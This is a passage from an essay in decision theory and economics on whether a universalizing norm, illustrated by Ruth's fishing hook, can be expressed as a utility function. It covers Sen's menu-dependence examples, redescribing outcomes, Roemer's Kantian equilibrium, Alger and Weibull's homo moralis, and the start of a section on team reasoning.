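1. Ruth strictly prefers using the hook at the quiet lake, and strictly prefers refusing it at the keen lake.
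2. Using the hook has the same physical result at both lakes (15 fish for her, 10 for everyone else, a healthy lake), and so does refusing it (10 fish for everyone, a healthy lake).
3. A utility function over physical results represents her preferences only if it gives a higher number to whichever result she prefers.

Ruth's choice at the quiet lake requires u(15 fish) to be greater than u(10 fish), and her choice at the keen lake requires it to be smaller. No function can meet both requirements, because she has no single ranking of the two results. This problem doesn't depend on the disputed independence axiom, since Ruth faces no lottery.

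### Why altruism doesn't help

Including other people's catch in Ruth's utility function is not enough to express the norm. Suppose she values her own catch plus some fraction a of everyone else's. Using the hook is then worth 15 + 200a and refusing it is worth 10 + 200a. The difference is 5 at both lakes, so she maximizes her utility by using the hook at both, however much she cares about the others.

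Adding a dislike of inequality to the utility function doesn't express the norm either. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's (1999) model, a person loses some utility b for each unit by which she is ahead of the others on average. Using the hook would put Ruth 5 fish ahead, so it would be worth 15 − 5b to her, compared with 10 for refusing. She uses the hook at both lakes if b is below 1 and refuses it at both if b is above 1. Any utility function that depends only on the catches and the health of the lake also ranks the two choices the same way at both lakes, because the catches and the lake's health are the same at both.

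The lakes do differ in what the neighbours want. Suppose Ruth subtracts 3 points for every neighbour who wants more fish and doesn't get them. At the keen lake she loses 60 points whether or not she uses the hook, so the difference between her options is still 5. The neighbours' wishes can change her choice only if they change the value of her using the hook. For that to happen, fifteen fish must be worth less to her when others are holding back than when nobody else is interested, even though nobody is any worse off.

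### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which the options change. A dinner guest would like an apple from the fruit basket. When two apples are left, she takes one, but when only one is left, she politely declines it and has nothing.

Her choices break a consistency condition that Sen called property alpha. If someone chooses an option from a menu, she must choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it, or at least rank it equal best there. In Sen's example, if the world champion is from Pakistan, that player must also be the champion of Pakistan. The guest chooses an apple from a menu of two apples and nothing. If someone else takes the other apple first, she chooses nothing, even though the apple she would have chosen is still there.

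Anyone who maximizes a utility function over these options satisfies property alpha. If the guest takes an apple when there are two, that apple's utility must be at least as high as the utility of having nothing. Removing the other apple changes neither utility, so she should still be willing to take the one that remains.

Other people's choices can follow the same pattern for different reasons. In a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, he is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress returns to say there is also cherry, he says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. The joke is funny because the cherry pie gives him no reason to change his mind.

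R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) describes a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant that seems to offer only salmon and steak. He orders the salmon. On learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he switches to steak, because the longer menu suggests a good cook. An ordinary utility function can represent his choices if "steak" is treated as a lottery between a good steak and a bad one, since the news raises the chance of a good one. Sen's guest learns nothing about the apple, so this explanation doesn't apply to her.

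Treating her choices as partly random doesn't explain them either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality, a model that AI researchers often use to allow for imperfect choices. In this model, the probability of a choice c is proportional to e^(βE[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the guest takes a last apple only 5% of the time, the odds of her taking it are 1 to 19. Adding a second identical apple changes the odds of her taking either one to 2 to 19, so the model predicts that she will take an apple less than 10% of the time, but a polite guest who likes apples would take one nearly every time.

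The joke, the restaurant and the fruit basket share the same pattern of choices, but only the joke seems irrational. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His conclusion is about what choices can show by themselves, so it leaves open whether a utility function can represent the guest.

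### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen had already asked what moves people like the guest, and he distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when her concern for others affects her own welfare. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Sen also defined commitment in terms of choice, saying that a committed person may choose an act she expects to leave her worse off than another available act.

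He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. When asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should, while still wanting the large one.

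Ruth's refusal at the keen lake is a commitment in Sen's sense if she would enjoy the extra fish and feel no guilt about them. Sympathy can't explain it, because nobody is worse off if she uses the hook. Guilt could explain it, but then she would be refusing to avoid an unpleasant feeling, not out of commitment.

Commitment causes trouble for economists because, as Anderson (2001) points out in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, they use preferences to explain behaviour, to measure welfare and to define rationality. If Ruth acts from commitment, a function that predicts her behaviour doesn't measure how well off she is.

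The usual defence of a utility function is to drop the claim that it measures welfare. Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, note that economists normally read a player's payoffs as her ranking of outcomes all things considered and assume nothing about her motives. On this reading, Ruth's commitment is one of the things she considers. Tang and Xu instead divide a payoff into a part that reflects the player's true preferences and a part that distorts them, and use only the true part to measure welfare. This would work for a player driven by rage or envy, but Ruth's refusal doesn't fit either part well, because it does nothing for her welfare and she would presumably still endorse it after calm reflection.

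Sen later made the stronger claim, in *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), that a committed person may do something other than pursue her own goals, even if these include goals for other people. The philosopher Philip Pettit found this hard to understand, since someone who acts intentionally seems to have some goal of her own in acting. Daniel Hausman, another philosopher, suggested that economists should define preferences broadly enough to include commitments. If he is right, commitment gives no reason to doubt that a ranking exists, but we still need to say what it ranks.

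### Putting the norm into the outcome

The argument about the two lakes depends on its second premise, that using the hook has the same result at both. A defender of utility functions can reject this, just as we could distinguish flowers taken from the park from flowers given by a friend. Ruth gets 15 fish at either lake, but at the quiet lake nobody else wanted them, while at the keen lake she gets them by using the hook when twenty others have given it up. Once the results are described this way, it is easy to find a utility function that fits both choices.

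| Outcome for Ruth | Utility |
|---|---|
| 15 fish, with a hook nobody else wants | 5 |
| 10 fish, having refused the hook | 0 |
| 15 fish, with a hook that twenty others forgo | −1 |

The same method works for the dinner guest. A utility function can assign 1 to taking an apple and leaving another, 0 to having nothing, and −1 to taking the last apple. "Taking the last apple" wasn't on the larger menu, so she hasn't rejected anything she chose before, and she no longer violates property alpha.

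Almost any sensible person will look inconsistent if a description of the outcomes leaves out what they care about. For example, people distinguish money they earned from money they stole, even if the notes are identical. Including such distinctions in the outcomes is therefore not an ad hoc way to rescue expected utility theory.

Sen himself accepted a version of this reply. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguished a "culmination outcome", which includes only how things end up, from a "comprehensive outcome", which also includes how they came about. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads him to the most comfortable chair but refuse to rush for it, even though he would end up in the same chair. Sen thought such a guest could be maximizing over comprehensive outcomes, so his menu examples don't show that people who follow norms have no utility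 function.

The new function also makes predictions about lotteries. Suppose Ruth arrives at a lake without knowing whether it is quiet or keen. If the chance that it is keen is p, using the hook has an expected utility of

5(1 − p) + (−1)p = 5 − 6p.

She should use the hook if p is below 5/6 and refuse it if p is above 5/6. If she is instead indifferent at p = 1/2, for example, we would have to change the −1 to −5. We can therefore use her choices under uncertainty to measure how much the norm matters to her, just as we used lotteries between holiday cities to measure how much someone wanted to go to Bangkok.

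### A norm that admits no risk

Redescription has a limit if Ruth's norm is absolute, meaning that she refuses the hook whenever there is any chance that others are holding back. Let p be the probability that she is at the keen lake, and v the utility of using the hook there. Her refusal then requires 5(1 − p) + vp to be negative for every p above 0, and no number v is low enough. Even if v is minus a million, a one-in-a-million chance of being at the keen lake lowers the expected utility of using the hook only from 5 to about 4, so she should still use it.

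This Ruth violates the continuity axiom. She ranks refusing between using the hook at the quiet lake and using it at the keen lake, so the axiom requires some lottery between those two to be exactly as good as refusing. No such lottery exists for her, because she prefers using the hook only if the lake is certain to be quiet, and prefers refusing if there is any chance that it is keen.

If the forbidden act has a utility of minus infinity, a 10% chance of it is as bad as a 90% chance, so Ruth could no longer prefer the smaller risk of breaking her norm. We could represent her preferences with two numbers, comparing options first by the chance of breaking the norm and then, if that is equal, by the expected catch. But a pair of numbers ranked this way is not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

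Few people seem to treat everyday norms this way. No participant in the queue study treated its rule as absolute, and most drivers accept a small risk of killing someone, though they are not indifferent to killing. The result about continuity is sound, but it probably applies to few universalizers.

### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers use a similar method, called consequentializing, to turn a rival moral theory into a form of consequentialism. James Dreier set out the idea in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore later developed it. Portmore takes the features that make acts right or wrong under the rival theory and counts them when ranking the acts' outcomes. If a theory forbids lying, for example, an outcome in which someone lies ranks lower for that reason.

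Some rules can be expressed only by a ranking of outcomes that differs from person to person. Suppose a rule forbids you to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, one is better than two and you should break yours. Dreier therefore lets the ranking depend on the agent, so you can rank breaking one promise yourself as worse than two strangers each breaking one.

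In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argued that some moral theories can't take this form. He defined consequentialism as the view that everyone should do whatever makes the world best, according to a ranking that is the same for all. On this definition, a consequentialist theory must meet three conditions. It must be agent-neutral, so the promise rule doesn't qualify. It must avoid moral dilemmas, because in any finite set of acts, at least one has an outcome that no other beats. It must also satisfy what Brown calls dominance, which requires its verdicts in different choices to be consistent with one another. For example, no ranking of three outcomes can reproduce a theory that requires A over B, B over C and C over A.

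Ruth's norm never creates a dilemma, because it always permits her to leave the hook alone. It is less clear whether the norm is agent-neutral. Suppose she could stop two other people at the keen lake from using the hook only by using it herself. Someone who wants as few people as possible to exploit the others' restraint would use it. A universalizer might do the same, since the lake could be safer if everyone felt free to use the hook when that would stop two others from using it. If Ruth would still refuse, only a ranking specific to her can represent her.

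An individual utility function is already one person's own ranking, so Brown's first condition doesn't stop us from writing one for Ruth. That condition matters only if the function is supposed to measure what is good from everyone's point of view. The limits on dilemmas and circular verdicts apply to individual utility too, but they depend on a fixed description of outcomes. We can remove even the circularity if we may describe A differently whenever the alternative changes.

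### When two outcomes count as different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome tried to settle how outcomes should be described. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

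Broome's rule is that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to mind being a coward, staying at home counts as two different outcomes and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise it is a single outcome and he is being irrational. In Morgenbesser's case, it is hard to see why anyone should care whether there was cherry pie in the kitchen, so blueberry pie is the same outcome either way and his choices are inconsistent. The dinner guest has a reason to care whether she leaves an apple for someone else, so taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one when another is left.

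Ruth's case is harder to judge. If it is unfair to profit from other people's restraint, it is rational to prefer the fish from the quiet lake to the same number from the keen one, and the redescription is legitimate. If, as an act consequentialist would say, the neighbours' restraint is no reason to refuse harmless fish, then the two outcomes are the same by Broome's rule and Ruth is inconsistent. We therefore can't use the rule to decide whether her norm makes sense, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

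The rule also depends on the view that some preferences are irrational even when they are consistent. Followers of David Hume usually deny this, because they think reason can't tell us what to want. Broome pointed out that they therefore can't use his rule to keep the list of outcomes short. If it isn't irrational to want blueberry pie more when there is cherry in the kitchen, Morgenbesser's choices are as consistent as the guest's.

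Another difficulty is that Ruth can never choose between the outcomes that Broome's rule separates, because she decides whether to use the hook but not whether her neighbours want it. The completeness axiom still requires her to rank the fish from one lake against the fish from the other. We can infer a ranking by comparing each outcome with refusing, but this assumes that her preferences are transitive, and we cannot test that assumption by offering her a direct choice between the two outcomes.

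### What redescription costs

If an outcome may include anything, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, every outcome could include the date and the full menu, and the function could assign 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else she could have done. Such a function fits Ruth and the dinner guest perfectly, but it fits Morgenbesser and someone who chooses by rolling dice equally well.

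We can count the loss in an example with three desserts. There are four menus with at least two desserts: three pairs and the full set. A person can choose one dessert from each menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only six of these fit a strict ranking of the desserts, one for each possible order, so if she chose in any of the other 18 ways, we would know that she has no such ranking. If she chooses apple over blueberry and blueberry over cherry, a strict ranking also lets us predict that she will choose apple from the remaining two menus. Once the menu is part of the outcome, all 24 ways fit some ranking of the outcomes, and we can't predict her other choices from the first two.

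Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint that we learn little about how an AI system will behave by analyzing it in terms of expected utility. For people, how much we learn depends on which differences we count as part of the outcome before we look at their choices. The three-line table for Ruth counts only one difference and could easily turn out to be wrong. For example, it would be wrong if she used the hook at a second keen lake.

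The table also omits intermediate cases, such as a lake where three others want the hook. We could add a separate utility for each number of interested neighbours from 0 to 20, and do the same for lakes that can bear more or fewer hooks. Edelman and colleagues object that utility functions need impractically large sets of possible states to record the reasons behind preferences. We can avoid that problem here by using a single feature, whether more people want the hook than the lake can bear. This feature gives predictions for every lake, including ones Ruth has never seen. But we probably wouldn't have thought of it if we hadn't already known that she was universalizing.

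Sen's 1997 paper offers an alternative that leaves the norm out of the utility function. The norm removes certain options from the menu, and the person then chooses the best of what is left. The dinner guest prefers apples to nothing but doesn't consider taking the last one. Ruth prefers 15 fish to 10 at both lakes, but at the keen lake her norm rules out the hook.

The two accounts of Ruth agree about the original choices, but differ if the hook becomes more tempting. In the redescribed function, using the hook at the keen lake carries a penalty of 6 points, the difference between 5 and −1. If each fish is worth one point to her and a better hook would bring in 10 more fish instead of 5, she would gain 10 − 6 = 4 points by using it, so she should. If the norm removes the option, she refuses however many fish she could catch. The test isn't perfect, because taking more fish might also seem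 more unfair and so carry a larger penalty. Still, putting a norm into the utility function can change what we expect someone to do.

A further objection is that redescription reverses Ruth's reasoning. She ranks the outcome of using the hook low because she thinks using it is wrong, but redescription treats the low ranking as her reason for refusing. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), dismissed similar attempts to turn moral constraints into goals as "gimmicky". The objection seems right about why she refuses, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, since a utility function can fit her preferences without being the reason for them.

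### What "cannot be written as a utility function" can mean

Whether a utility function can express the norm mathematically depends on what the outcomes include. If they include only catches and the health of the lake, no utility function can express it, however altruistic. If they also include whether others are holding back, a utility function can express the norm unless it is so absolute that it violates continuity. Even an absolute norm has an ordinal utility function as long as no lotteries are involved, since Ruth can still rank the three outcomes in her table.

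Edelman and colleagues' claim that some norm-driven choices cannot be represented "at all" is therefore too strong if it is about representation. They have a better case if they mean that maximizing an individual utility function poorly describes how people like Ruth decide. They also cite Anderson for the idea that people may decide as members of a cooperative group, which is a claim about who is choosing. We can't use Ruth's table of utilities to test that idea, because the same numbers would fit her choices whether she asked what she should do or what all twenty-one people at the lake should do.

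## Kantian optimization: a different utility or a different way of choosing

Economists have modelled universalizing both as a way of choosing and as a preference. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, gives people ordinary preferences but changes how they choose. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep the usual way of choosing and put the norm into the utility function.

### Ten fishers on one lake

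Economists usually assume that a person asks which act is best for her, given what everyone else is doing. If everyone has found such an act, so that nobody could gain by changing alone, the group is in a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Roemer's Kantian asks instead which action she would most like everyone to take. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone takes the same action e*, and each player i likes this at least as much as everyone taking any other action e:

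Vᵢ(e*, …, e*) ≥ Vᵢ(e, …, e).

Here Vᵢ is the player's ordinary payoff, with nothing added for fairness or for other people's welfare.

Suppose ten people fish in a lake. Each chooses an effort e and earns e(110 − E), where E is their total effort. Each unit of effort therefore earns less as total effort rises.

A fisher who takes the others' total effort R as given earns e(110 − R − e), which is highest at e = (110 − R)/2. If all ten reason this way, they settle where R = 9e, so e = 10. Their total effort is 100, and each earns 10 × 10 = 100. A Kantian fisher imagines that the other nine will match her effort, so she maximizes e(110 − 10e) by choosing e = 5.5. If all ten do this, each earns 5.5 × 55 = 302.5, about three times as much for about half the effort.

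She can reach this answer without caring about anyone else. She decides against a longer day because, if the other nine also fished longer, they would thin out her own catch. Roemer argues that this makes cooperation less demanding than altruism, since people only have to see that they share an interest.

Her restraint still lowers her own earnings. If the other nine keep to 5.5, she could raise her effort to 30.25 and earn about 915, which would cut the others' earnings to about 166 each. If the other nine fish at 10 and she keeps to 5.5, she earns about 80 when she could have earned 100.

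### When the fishers differ

People with different boats or tastes seldom agree on one action for everybody, so a simple Kantian equilibrium often doesn't exist. Roemer (2010) therefore considered changes to people's current effort. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, nobody would like to multiply everyone's effort by the same factor, so Vᵢ(re₁, …, reₙ) is highest at r = 1 for every player i. A fisher who would like to stay out 10% longer does so only if she would like everyone to stay out 10% longer.

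Hunters who share their catch equally might think in hours instead. A hunter who wants to take a two-hour nap does so only if he would like all the hunters to do the same. Roemer calls the result an additive Kantian equilibrium.

The choice between percentages and hours matters. Suppose Ada and Bo have a smaller lake to themselves. Each earns e(80 − E) minus the cost of effort, which is e²/2 for Ada and e² for Bo, who has a heavier boat.

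| How they choose | Ada's effort | Bo's effort | Ada's payoff | Bo's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies to each other | 21.8 | 14.5 | 714 | 423 |
| Same percentage change for both | 20 | 10 | 800 | 400 |
| Same change in hours for both | 16.8 | 12.6 | 709 | 479 |

In the second row, multiplying both efforts by r would give Ada 1600r − 800r² and Bo 800r − 400r². Both payoffs are highest at r = 1, so neither would want both of them to increase or reduce their fishing by the same factor.

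Roemer proved that such equilibria are Pareto efficient, which means that no other combination of efforts would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Roemer (2018) states the theorem for the simple, multiplicative and additive forms, provided the game is strictly monotone, meaning that either everyone always gains when others do more, or everyone always loses. For the multiplicative form, everyone's effort must also be above zero. If nobody contributes to a public good, doubling all the contributions changes nothing, so contributing nothing is an equilibrium even if everyone could do much better.

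The proof for the lake starts by supposing that some other combination of efforts makes at least one person better off than the Kantian one and nobody worse off. Let r be the smallest factor by which anyone's effort has changed. If some people's efforts have changed by more than r, a person whose effort changed by r would be better off if theirs were multiplied by only r too. She would then prefer multiplying everyone's effort by r to the Kantian equilibrium, which contradicts the definition. If everyone's effort has changed by exactly r, the definition already implies that nobody is better off.

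Some familiar games aren't monotone. In one, a couple want to spend the evening together, but she would rather go dancing and he would rather watch boxing. Roemer gives payoffs for which the best common rule is for each to choose their own favourite about half the time, for an average of 0.44 each. If she always went to the boxing and he went 60% of the time, she would get 0.45 and he would get 0.60. Both do better by behaving differently, but a simple Kantian considers only what happens if they behave alike.

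Even an efficient outcome can leave someone worse off than ordinary self-interest would. Bo loses 23 points if he and Ada switch from best replies to thinking in percentages, and Ada loses 5 if they switch to thinking in hours. Grillo (2026) considers this an important limitation, because the essence of cooperation is that everyone benefits. In Grillo's model, people settle on an efficient outcome that gives everyone the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Ada and Bo would each get about 29 points more than in the first row of the table.

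The problem of how to describe an act arises again in the table. Whether John may use his hook depends on how narrowly we describe his act, and how much Bo may fish depends on whether "the same change" means the same percentage or the same number of hours. We could also count effort from a different starting point, such as hours beyond the first five. With suitable starting points, any efficient combination of positive efforts can pass the multiplicative test. Roemer sees no ethical reason why fishers should think in percentages and hunters in hours, and suggests that societies found the method that worked for them through random cultural evolution.

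### Putting the norm into the utility

Alger and Weibull call their universalizer *homo moralis*, by analogy with *homo oeconomicus*, the selfish agent of economic theory. Let π(x, y) be what she earns by doing x when the other player does y. Her utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x).

The first term contains her actual payoff, and the second contains the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does. The weight k runs from 0 to 1 and measures her degree of morality.

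Suppose she plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 to her, and defecting is worth 5(1 − k) + k = 5 − 4k. Cooperating is at least as good if k is 1/2 or more. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth (1 − k) + k = 1, so cooperating is at least as good if k is 1/3 or more.

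With a k of 0.4, she cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, because defecting earns her 2 extra points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The moral term gives cooperation the same advantage in both cases.

The formula extends to the ten fishers if the moral term imagines all ten doing the same. Ten people with the same k settle on an effort of

e = 110/(11 + 9k).

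This gives 10 for selfish fishers and 5.5 for those with k = 1. At k = 1/2, each fishes at about 7.1 and earns about 277, so partial morality is enough to get most of the benefit.

When k is 1, *homo moralis* maximizes π(x, x), as Roemer's simple Kantian does, so the two theories predict the same behaviour in any symmetric game. They differ in how they explain it. Roemer's fisher wants fish and chooses what would get her the most if everyone acted alike. *Homo moralis* chooses what is best for her given what others do, but part of what she wants is to do whatever would work best if everyone did it.

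The moral term in her utility depends on what would happen if the other player did x, even though he actually does y. The utilities we gave Ruth depended instead on the fact that twenty neighbours at the lake were holding back. *Homo moralis* doesn't take her neighbours' wishes into account. With a high enough k, she would refuse the hook even at the quiet lake, because she would imagine twenty people who don't want the hook using it. The test that Levine and colleagues studied differs in this respect, because it counts only people who would like to act.

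If she can only cooperate or defect, we can still attach a number to each result of the prisoner's dilemma, such as 5 − 4k when she defects against a cooperator. We can't do this if she can also toss a coin to decide. Suppose k is 1/2 and the other player cooperates, which makes cooperating and defecting both worth 3. If she tosses a fair coin, her actual payoff averages 4. If both players tossed coins, she would average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Tossing the coin is therefore worth 4/2 + 2.25/2 = 3.125, more than either act.

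She is indifferent between two acts but prefers a coin toss between them, which violates the independence axiom. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that her preferences generally break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but deny that she is irrational, since she still maximizes a continuous utility function. That function depends on the players' strategies, including the probabilities they choose, whereas an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility depends only on the results.

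### Why evolution might favour some morality

Alger and Weibull arrived at their Kantian formula by asking which preferences would survive if people met in pairs, played a game, and passed on their preferences according to how much they earned. They allowed almost any preferences and assumed that players couldn't see each other's.

The answer depends on how often like meets like. Let σ be the chance that someone of a very rare type meets another person of her own type. If people meet at random, σ is close to 0, and if they meet only their own type, it is 1. Now suppose that nearly everyone does y, and that a few newcomers do x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets a resident, so on average she earns

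(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x).

This is the utility of a *homo moralis* whose k equals σ. If the residents already maximize it, newcomers can't earn more by acting differently. Alger and Weibull proved that this type resists any rare type that would behave differently, provided that *homo moralis* always has a unique best reply. Selfishness survives when people meet at random, but it generally doesn't when people meet their own type more often than chance and each player's payoff depends on what the other does.

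σ is 1/2 for siblings who each take their values from a randomly chosen parent. If schools teach pupils how to do business, σ for new business partners is the chance that a graduate teams up with a former schoolmate. The same people could therefore evolve to be quite moral with their families and selfish in a large market.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, a paper by other economists, gives a counterexample to the theorem's central claim and a way to repair it. The result also fails if pairs can settle on equilibria in which they randomize or play different roles. If randomizing is allowed, any stable type behaves like an ordinary altruist. The evolutionary argument still supports some concern beyond one's own payoff, but the case for a specifically Kantian concern depends on how pairs settle on an equilibrium.

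### Kantians and altruists

At the lake, a Kantian and an altruist can behave identically. If each of the ten fishers adds a fraction a of every other fisher's payoff to her own, each settles on an effort of 110/(11 + 9a), the same formula as for *homo moralis* with a in place of k. If we saw all ten fishing at an effort of 7.1, we couldn't tell whether they gave half their weight to universalizing or cared half as much about each other as about themselves.

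We could find out by changing what the others do. Suppose a and k are both 1/2, and the other nine stay ashore. The altruist raises her effort to 55, because nobody else is there to lose fish. *Homo moralis* raises hers only to 10, because she still considers what would happen if all ten people fished as she does. If instead the other nine raise their total effort to 80, the altruist stops fishing to spare their catch, while *homo moralis* continues at about 6.4.

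Her restraint on the empty lake benefits nobody and lowers her actual payoff by about 2,000 points. Alger and Weibull give a case, which they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, where a Kantian leaves both players worse off. Suppose everyone in a country does A and earns 0.5 per meeting. A visitor who does B against A earns 1 and gives the native 2, but two people who both do B earn nothing. A selfish or altruistic visitor does B. A visitor with a k of 1 looks for the best rule for both players to follow and does A 60% of the time. He then averages 0.7 and the native averages 1.1, both less than if he were selfish.

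Roemer proved that no single way of turning two people's ordinary utilities into altruistic ones reproduces the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium in every fishing economy. Altruism can reproduce Kantian behaviour when a person's utility is her catch minus a cost of effort, as it is on both lakes above. If Ada and Bo each try to maximize the sum of their two payoffs, they choose 20 and 10, just as they do when they think in percentages.

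This theorem shows that a Kantian isn't just an altruist, but it doesn't rule out a utility representation of Kantian choice, because it covers only functions of how well off the two people actually are. The utility of *homo moralis* also depends on a hypothetical payoff, and with a k of 1 it reproduces the simple Kantian's choices.

### Looking for Kantians in experiments

Roemer reinterpreted a trust experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues (2009). Two players start with equal sums, and the first can give some of hers to the second. The experimenters multiply the gift, and the second player can return as much as he likes. A risk-averse person who didn't yet know her role would want the first player to give everything and the second to return enough to split the total equally.

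In 3 of 34 games, the players did exactly that. In 11, the first player gave everything, and in 9 of those 11 the second returned at least as much as the first had started with. In 4 games, nobody gave anything, as selfish players would in a Nash equilibrium. Roemer concludes that he cannot reject the hypothesis that a significant number of people are Kantians, but this is weak support for it. A first player may give everything because she trusts her partner's generosity, and a second player who dislikes inequality would also split the total equally.

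A field experiment on a British fruit farm has the same difficulty. Each day, the farmer divided a fixed wage bill among about 40 pickers in proportion to how much they picked, so anyone who worked faster reduced the others' pay. The longer the pickers had worked under this scheme, the more they held back. Oriana Bandiera and her colleagues, who ran the experiment, considered two explanations, altruism and a tacit agreement backed by threats. Roemer finds it more likely that the pickers had learned to think like Kantians. All three explanations fit the slower picking, which was good for the pickers and bad for the farmer.

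A prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn separates the theories better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist needs an a of at least 2/3 to cooperate after the other player has cooperated, but only 1/4 to cooperate after the other player has defected. An altruist who would cooperate in the first case would therefore also cooperate in the second. *Homo moralis* can cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection if she universalizes her whole plan, because nobody would defect first if everyone followed it.

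*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of game to compare six utility functions. According to the 2017 working paper, each participant chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move by the other player. Participants also stated how they expected others to reply, so the researchers could test each function using these stated expectations. The functions differed clearly in how well they explained the choices, even after the researchers allowed for the number of adjustable parameters in each.

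Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions*, estimated how much weight participants in laboratory social dilemmas gave to universalizing and to being ahead of or behind the other player. They estimated these weights for each person and for the participants as a whole, and then grouped people into types. They report that the data were best described by two or three types, which all gave some weight to universalizing but differed in whether they disliked being ahead, being behind, or both.

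The moral part of this result seems more robust than the social part. An earlier draft, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), described one type as averse to inequality and the other as spiteful, but both types already had a Kantian concern. But the types are statistical groups, so a positive k for a type doesn't mean that every member universalizes.

The utility of *homo moralis* equals the expected payoff of a selfish player who believes that, with probability k, the other player will copy whatever she does. A researcher who sees only a player's choices therefore can't tell whether a positive k reflects a moral concern or a mistaken belief about her influence.

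### My choice does not cause yours

The game theorist Ken Binmore criticized Kantian arguments for cooperation in *Playing Fair* (1994). Two people who reason in the same way may well do the same thing, but neither can choose for both, because if one changed her mind, the other wouldn't change his. On this view, a fisher who chooses 5.5 because everyone would earn 302.5 is engaging in magical thinking. Her choice doesn't affect what the other nine do, and if they choose 5.5, she could earn 915 by choosing differently.

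Roemer's fisher can know that the others won't copy her and still ask what she would like everyone to do, because she thinks it fair to hold herself to the same standard. This answers the charge of false belief, but it weakens Roemer's claim that her motive can be pure self-interest. Self-interest explains why she would like everyone to fish at 5.5, but not why she does so herself when she could earn three times as much by fishing more. Roemer says that the Kantian method embodies a sense of fairness, and this seems to be what stops her from fishing more.

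He also points out that few people are unconditional Kantians, and that most cooperate only if they trust that enough others will. In a village of 100 fishers, one might restrain himself regardless, a second once she sees one other person do it, a third once he sees two, and so on. The first fisher's example would eventually bring in the whole village. If he too waited to see one other person do it, nobody would start, although everyone is willing to cooperate. Roemer calls people who cooperate without waiting "saints".

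Trust keeps a Kantian from being the only one to hold back, but the temptation to cheat remains, because cheating brings the largest gain when everyone else cooperates. Ostrom's studies of fisheries and other commons suggest that punishment helps. Roemer replies that punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off, so selfish people wouldn't do it in the last round. Cooperation would then fail in that round, and so in the one before it, and so on back to the first. He infers that those who do punish are Kantians too. But villagers who share a commons rarely know which season will be the last, and standard game theory can explain why selfish people cooperate when another round is always likely.

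Alger and Weibull avoid the objection in another way. *Homo moralis* takes the other player's act as given and chooses the best reply according to her own utility, so she makes no mistake about causes. Binmore could still ask why she cares about an imaginary world. In the evolutionary model, where people often meet others who act as they do, her type does well even though her choice has no effect on her partner's. That explains how the concern could have spread, but it gives her no reason to act on it when she meets a stranger.

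In all of these replies, the decision still belongs to one person, who controls one of the ten efforts. The ten fishers together control all ten, so the objection is weaker if the question is what they should do as a team.

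## Team reasoning: the group as the one who chooses

In theories of team reasoning, each of the ten fishers asks what all ten should do. She works out which combination of efforts would be best for the group and then does her own part. Her payoffs stay the same, and she doesn't have to believe that her choice affects anyone else's. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the best-known of these theories, originally to explain how people solve a much easier problem than sharing a lake.

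### The Hi-Lo game

In the Hi-Lo game, two people each pick High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both pick High, 1 if both pick Low, and nothing if their picks differ. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, illustrate the game with a burning building with two children in one room and a third in another. Two neighbours have entered from different sides. Each has time to reach only one room, and they can rescue the children in it only if they both go there.

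They should obviously both go to the room with two children, but a neighbour who looks only for the best reply to the other's choice can't conclude this. If she expects him to go to the single child, she should go there too, because saving one child is better than saving none. Both picking Low is therefore a Nash equilibrium, just as both picking High is.

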